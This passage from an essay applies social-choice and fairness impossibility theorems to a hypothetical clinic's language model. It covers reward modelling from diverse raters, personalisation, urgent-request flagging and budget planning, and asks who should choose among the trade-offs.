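Hare argues that she should choose the first agency, because both offer an even chance of each career and only the first adds a bonus. But if we compare the results of each toss separately, law with a bonus is unranked against music, and music with a bonus is unranked against law. A system that compared its options only in this way would have no basis for choosing the bonus.

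Eckersley lists other things a system could do when its options are unranked, including asking a person, looking for a clearly better action, doing research or doing nothing, and admits that none is ideal. If the system has a probability that each action is best, it could choose the most probable one when it leads the next by some margin, and otherwise ask for supervision. But the probability that an action is best doesn't measure how much is at stake. An action could have a 90 percent chance of being slightly better than the alternative and a 10 percent chance of being catastrophic.

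Asking a person is useful if she has information the system lacks. If the options really are incomparable, she has no better ranking to report, though she may have the authority to choose. Waiting is useful if more information is coming, but it is also an option, and it can be worse than the ones left unranked. If a hospital's system can't rank two patients who both need the last bed, leaving the bed empty is worse than giving it to either of them.

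## Which escapes designers of AI objectives can use

Suppose a network of clinics uses a language model to answer patients' health questions and alert a nurse to urgent requests. The managers would also like it to help plan next year's budget. Its designers face a different impossibility theorem in each task.

The clinics train the answers by asking many raters which of two answers they prefer and fitting one reward model to all the replies. Arrow's theorem applies to combining the raters' preferences. Sen's paradox applies to couples who share an account, because each partner has choices that belong to that partner alone. The fairness theorem applies to the flags, because they affect groups of patients with different rates of urgent illness. Arrhenius's theorems apply to a budget that pays for fertility treatment, because it changes who will exist.

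Designers can collect richer feedback, randomise, give different users different answers, and hand some decisions to a person. They can't make raters agree or make two groups of patients fall ill equally often. In the table, "open" means a change removes the conflict, "price" means it helps only in part or has a drawback, and "closed" means the conflict remains or the designers can't make the change.

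| Escape | One reward model | Shared assistant | Triage | Budget planning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaken a condition | Price: without independence, near-duplicate answers can change the result | Price: someone waives a right, or both get an outcome they like less | Price: equal error rates in the decisions alone require an accurate tool | Price: milder conditions still clash, so one has to go entirely |
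| Accept small violations | Price: rewards contradict some majorities | Price: each conflict overrides a right or an agreement | Price: the gaps shrink only as predictions improve | Closed: there is no agreed measure of their size |
| Restrict the cases | Closed: designers can't make raters agree | Closed: they can't stop people caring about each other's choices | Closed: they can't set base rates | Price: comparing populations of similar size leaves out the hardest choices |
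| Use more information | Price: strength of preference helps only if people's scales are comparable | Closed: caring more about a decision doesn't make it yours | Price: better data narrow the gaps without closing them | Closed: the theorems already assume exact welfare |
| Draw lots or take turns | Price: the mix can include bad answers | Closed: any lottery overrides a right or an agreement | Closed: lots can equalise error rates but not keep calibration | Closed: a draw doesn't show which future is better |
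| Leave pairs unranked and ask a person | Price: one rater can block a ranking | Closed: each right and agreement requires a ranking | Closed: a nurse's decisions have error rates too | Price: the person has no ranking either |
| Personalise | Open if an answer affects only its user | Open on the same terms | Closed: risk scores are already individual | Closed: everyone shares one future |

### Combining the raters' judgments

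Pooling comparisons determines how much each rater's opinion counts, even if nobody chose the weights. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) proposes that developers choose a voting rule openly, as a separate step in training. In one version, a jury ranks the possible answers to each question, the rule combines the rankings, and the reward model learns from the result. Because the rule uses only rankings, it has to violate independence to avoid giving jurors vetoes or putting a dictator or an oligarchy in control.

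In another version, the developer trains a model to predict how a person with given characteristics would rate an answer. The developer then applies the model to a sample of characteristics that matches the people the system will affect, and combines the predicted ratings. The clinics could use this to correct for having too many young raters. But they would be counting the predicted opinions of people they never asked, and the more finely they divide patients into groups, the fewer real raters each prediction is based on.

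Raters can also exaggerate. In an example from Conitzer and colleagues, two raters give an answer 6 out of 10 and a third thinks it deserves 3. If the developer averages the ratings, the third rater can lower the score from 5 to 4 by reporting 0. If the developer takes the median, the score is 6 whatever she reports. For health advice, using the median could be dangerous, since the third rater may be the only one who noticed that two drugs interact badly. Conitzer and colleagues suggest that developers might give more weight to experienced raters. That would make sense here for questions of fact, but developers would no longer be treating raters alike.

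Richer feedback helps more if the developer knows who gave it. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) proves that when there are at least two types of user, no method can reliably learn how answers rank by average reward without information about the raters. The developer must either record something about each rater or settle for an approximation.

A more cautious designer could rank answers only when everyone agrees, as the strong Pareto rule does. *A Statistical Case Against Empirical Human-AI Alignment* (2025) describes a common version of this approach, which keeps only the *Pareto front*, the set of options that no other option beats in every rater's judgment. With thousands of raters, this rules out very few answers, because one contrary rater can keep an answer in the set.

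The reward model's features set a further limit. Dong and colleagues showed that a model with more detailed features treats fewer different answers as the same, but leaves more preferences that no rewards can fit. For example, no rewards can fit their cycle of two-thirds majorities, because the reward would have to fall by log 2 at each of three steps and still return to its starting value.

Developers have to find a suitable level of detail for each dataset by testing, because training the features and the rewards together can't be relied on to find the best one. In the June 2026 analysis by Dong and colleagues, joint training isn't guaranteed to reduce either kind of error from one round to the next, and it can settle only when all the answers still in use have the same reward.

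For health advice, the lowest total error may be the wrong target. If the features are too coarse to distinguish "take ibuprofen" from "take ibuprofen unless you are pregnant", the reward model can't score the safer answer higher. The clinics should use features fine enough to separate the two, even if the rewards then fit some of the raters' other preferences badly.

### Different answers for different users

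The clinics don't need a collective ranking of answers that affect only the person who asked. *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles* (2026) observes that one central policy works well where people largely agree, as on factual questions, but often takes a stance that doesn't suit the user on matters such as lifestyle or careers. Developers can include the user's preferences in the prompt to adapt a model without retraining. One patient could get a blunt prognosis and another a gentle one.

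Personalising a model is different from making it represent disagreement in a population. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026) reviews 70 works and sorts the aims of such *pluralistic* models into three types. Suppose a patient asks whether to have an optional knee operation. Under *Overton pluralism*, the model sets out the range of views that people hold. Under *steerable pluralism*, it answers faithfully from a stated perspective, such as that of someone who wants to avoid surgery. Under *distributional pluralism*, it recommends the operation as often as people in a chosen population would.

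Matching public opinion in this way might suit a simulated survey, but a patient learns nothing about her knee from an answer drawn at random from other people's opinions. Matching can also hide mistakes. Wu and Bodhwani give an example of two equally large groups, where 80 percent of one and 20 percent of the other favour an option. A model that swaps the two groups' figures still matches the overall figure of 50 percent.

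Halpern and colleagues warn that personalising a model can narrow what users read and reinforce what they already believe, and they report calls to limit the practice. For example, a patient who distrusts vaccines may prefer answers that support her distrust. The clinics could let patients decide how much detail they get, or how to weigh a treatment's side effects against its benefits, but should not let them choose the model's answers about what is safe.

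Competition might encourage developers to personalise. *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (2026) studies a market in which no provider's aims match any user's. If providers can tailor their models to individuals, and their aims relate to users' aims in a certain way, every user gets the benefits of a fully aligned model. If providers must offer everyone the same model, the guarantee needs a stronger condition. The guarantee is little help to patients whose clinic offers only one model and who can't easily move to another clinic.

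### Decisions that affect several people

Personalising answers does not avoid the conflict when one user's answer affects other people. For instance, antibiotics for one patient's sore throat can contribute to resistance that harms other patients. Wu and Bodhwani accept that combining preferences into a single target can be useful when a system must choose an action. Conitzer and colleagues point out that building several systems can divide people unnecessarily, is sometimes impossible for a national government, and may lead to conflict between the systems.

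A shared account could reproduce the case of Ana and Ben, the couple with one free place on a diet programme. The assistant avoided overruling Ana by offering her the place first and telling her that Ben would take it if she declined. In a clinic, Ben's plans are medical information, so the assistant should ask for his consent before telling her. If he refuses consent, Ana may decline the place without knowing that he will take it, although both would prefer her to have it. The assistant should accept that risk to protect his privacy.

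When the clinics must settle on one policy for many patients, *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, from August 2026, offers a way to compare the consequences. It describes a model by its effects on people instead of by its internal settings. Consider questions with two possible answers. Let $\alpha$ list the differences between the answers' features, let $p$ be the probability that the model gives the first answer, and let $\theta_n$ list how much person $n$ cares about each feature. The model's *impact* $\psi$ and the person's welfare $U_n$ are

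$$\psi=\text{average over questions of }\alpha\left(p-\tfrac12\right),\qquad U_n=\theta_n\cdot\psi.$$

Choosing between the answers by coin toss gives everyone a welfare of zero. Since welfare is a weighted sum of the entries in $\psi$, a developer can maximise total welfare with standard methods and add constraints such as a minimum welfare for each person. A minimum works like extra weight for the people who would otherwise fall below it.

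Suppose the clinics have to choose a single style for delivering all prognoses. Ninety patients have a preference of strength 1 for a blunt style, and ten have a preference of strength 20 for a gentle one.

| Policy | Chance of a blunt prognosis | Total welfare |
|---|---|---|
| Follow a randomly chosen patient | 90% | −44 |
| Maximise total welfare | 0% | 55 |
| Make nobody worse off than under a coin toss | 50% | 0 |

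Protecting everyone leaves no gain here, because the two groups want opposite things and there is only one question. With more questions, a patient who loses on one could gain on another. The table also relies on comparing how strongly different patients prefer their choices, which the paper estimates from how consistently each person chooses.

The first policy is a random dictatorship, so no patient can gain by misreporting her preferences. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* proves that developers can implement it, exactly or as closely as they like, in a single model instead of keeping one for each patient. Ordinary training on pooled comparisons has a similar effect, on average, to following a random rater on each question, if the training questions resemble the real ones and the model gives answers with the probabilities its rewards imply instead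 of always giving the highest-reward answer. The paper calls random dictatorship "unanimous" only in the sense that it does what people want when they all have identical preferences. This condition is much weaker than Arrow's.

### Flagging urgent requests

Suppose 20 percent of older patients' requests and 5 percent of younger patients' requests are urgent. Suppose also that, in both groups, half of the requests the model flags are urgent and it misses a tenth of the urgent ones. By Chouldechova's identity, the model must then flag 22.5 percent of the non-urgent requests from older patients but only 4.7 percent of those from younger patients.

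A false flag leads to an unnecessary call from a nurse, while a miss could leave a heart attack untreated. The clinics therefore have good reason to insist on low and equal miss rates and accept the gap in false flag rates. They would have to reconsider if the unnecessary calls made urgent patients wait.

Handing uncertain cases to a nurse doesn't remove the conflict, because the same equation applies to her decisions. But she can ask for information missing from the patient's message, and more accurate decisions allow smaller gaps.

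### Planning the budget

Eckersley's warning about medical tools applies here because allocating doctors' time, tests and money affects people's life span, quality of life and fertility. He argues that a system doesn't avoid the population theorems by using quality-adjusted life years, which the UK's National Health Service uses to weight each year of life gained by its quality.

Suppose the clinics can afford one of two programmes. Fertility treatment would lead to ten births, each with 80 good years ahead. Stroke care would give 200 existing patients three good years each. If every year counts, fertility treatment is better, with 800 years to 600, even ignoring the benefit to the parents. If only existing people count, stroke care is better, with 600 years to 0. If the planner subtracts anywhere from 0 to 40 years for each new person, the births are worth between 400 and 800 years. That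 range includes stroke care's 600, so the programmes are unranked.

The clinics could ask patients what to do, but only people who already exist can reply. Eckersley notes that learning objectives from existing people may commit a system to prioritizing their interests. The model would be more useful if it showed how the result depends on the value assigned to a new life, and the people responsible for the budget made the choice.

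### Whether real systems meet the worst cases

Many of the theorems show only that a rule fails in some possible case, which may never occur in a clinic. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (August 2026) gives this objection some support. Random dictatorship can do arbitrarily badly when a few people care intensely about something and a large majority mildly prefers the opposite, as in the prognosis example. The paper did not find this pattern in data on kidney allocation, food donation, trolley problems or AI answers. In the kidney and food data, people mostly wanted the same things and differed in how much they cared.

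Some people can still lose even when there is no worst case. Among 2,387 people who had compared AI answers, maximising total welfare, pooling the comparisons and random dictatorship each left some worse off than a coin toss would have. Setting a minimum for everyone prevented this but lowered average welfare, and most of the drop came from protecting a small number of people.

An and Du argue that worst-case analysis can be too pessimistic, because it rules out methods that work well on realistic data. They add that its guarantees can also be too optimistic, since they may fail when the data change or people start to game the system. They describe a similar problem with auctions designed by machine learning, which developers test by searching for profitable false bids. A weak search can miss these bids and make an auction look safe. A clinic that tested its raters' incentives with only a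 few simple lies could make the same mistake.

The objection does not weaken the fairness theorem. That conflict arises whenever an imperfect tool is used on two groups with different base rates, as is the case in most clinics.

### Who chooses the escape

Every escape in the table disadvantages somebody, so choosing one is itself a contested value judgment. Even choosing a voting rule involves such a judgment. Conitzer and colleagues give an example with 23 voters, whom we can treat as raters of three answers.

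| Raters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 4 | A, B, C |
| 4 | A, C, B |
| 9 | B, C, A |
| 4 | C, A, B |
| 2 | C, B, A |

Borda's rule puts C first, with 25 points to B's 24 and A's 20. If we instead remove the answer with the fewest first places and recount, C is eliminated and A beats B by 12 to 11. The majority's preferences form a cycle, and dropping its narrowest victory puts B first. So whoever chooses among these rules can decide which answer wins.

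The developer usually makes this choice by default. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* acknowledges that its weights and minimums concentrate power in whoever sets them. It adds that ordinary training already concentrates power less visibly, through the choice of raters. It leaves open who should decide. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) doubts that developers will be impartial, because even those with a public mission have to raise money and obey the governments of the countries where they work.

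Conitzer and colleagues suggest recruiting a representative panel, as organisers of citizens' assemblies do, or letting the people affected elect representatives or delegate their say to someone they trust. This would involve more people, but somebody still has to decide who counts as affected and how the panel votes. If the panel votes on its own voting rule, it needs another rule for that vote.

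In practice, this regress has to stop with someone whose authority people already accept for other reasons. A patient can decide how to hear a prognosis because it is hers. Patients can't each set the triage policy, so that decision belongs with a health authority that they can complain to and that can change it. A budget that affects who will be born needs even wider public approval, though the people it brings into existence can't take part. Writing the training objective gives a developer no comparable authority. But the developer knows which conditions the system violates and can measure who is worse off as a result, and should publish both so that others can challenge the choice.
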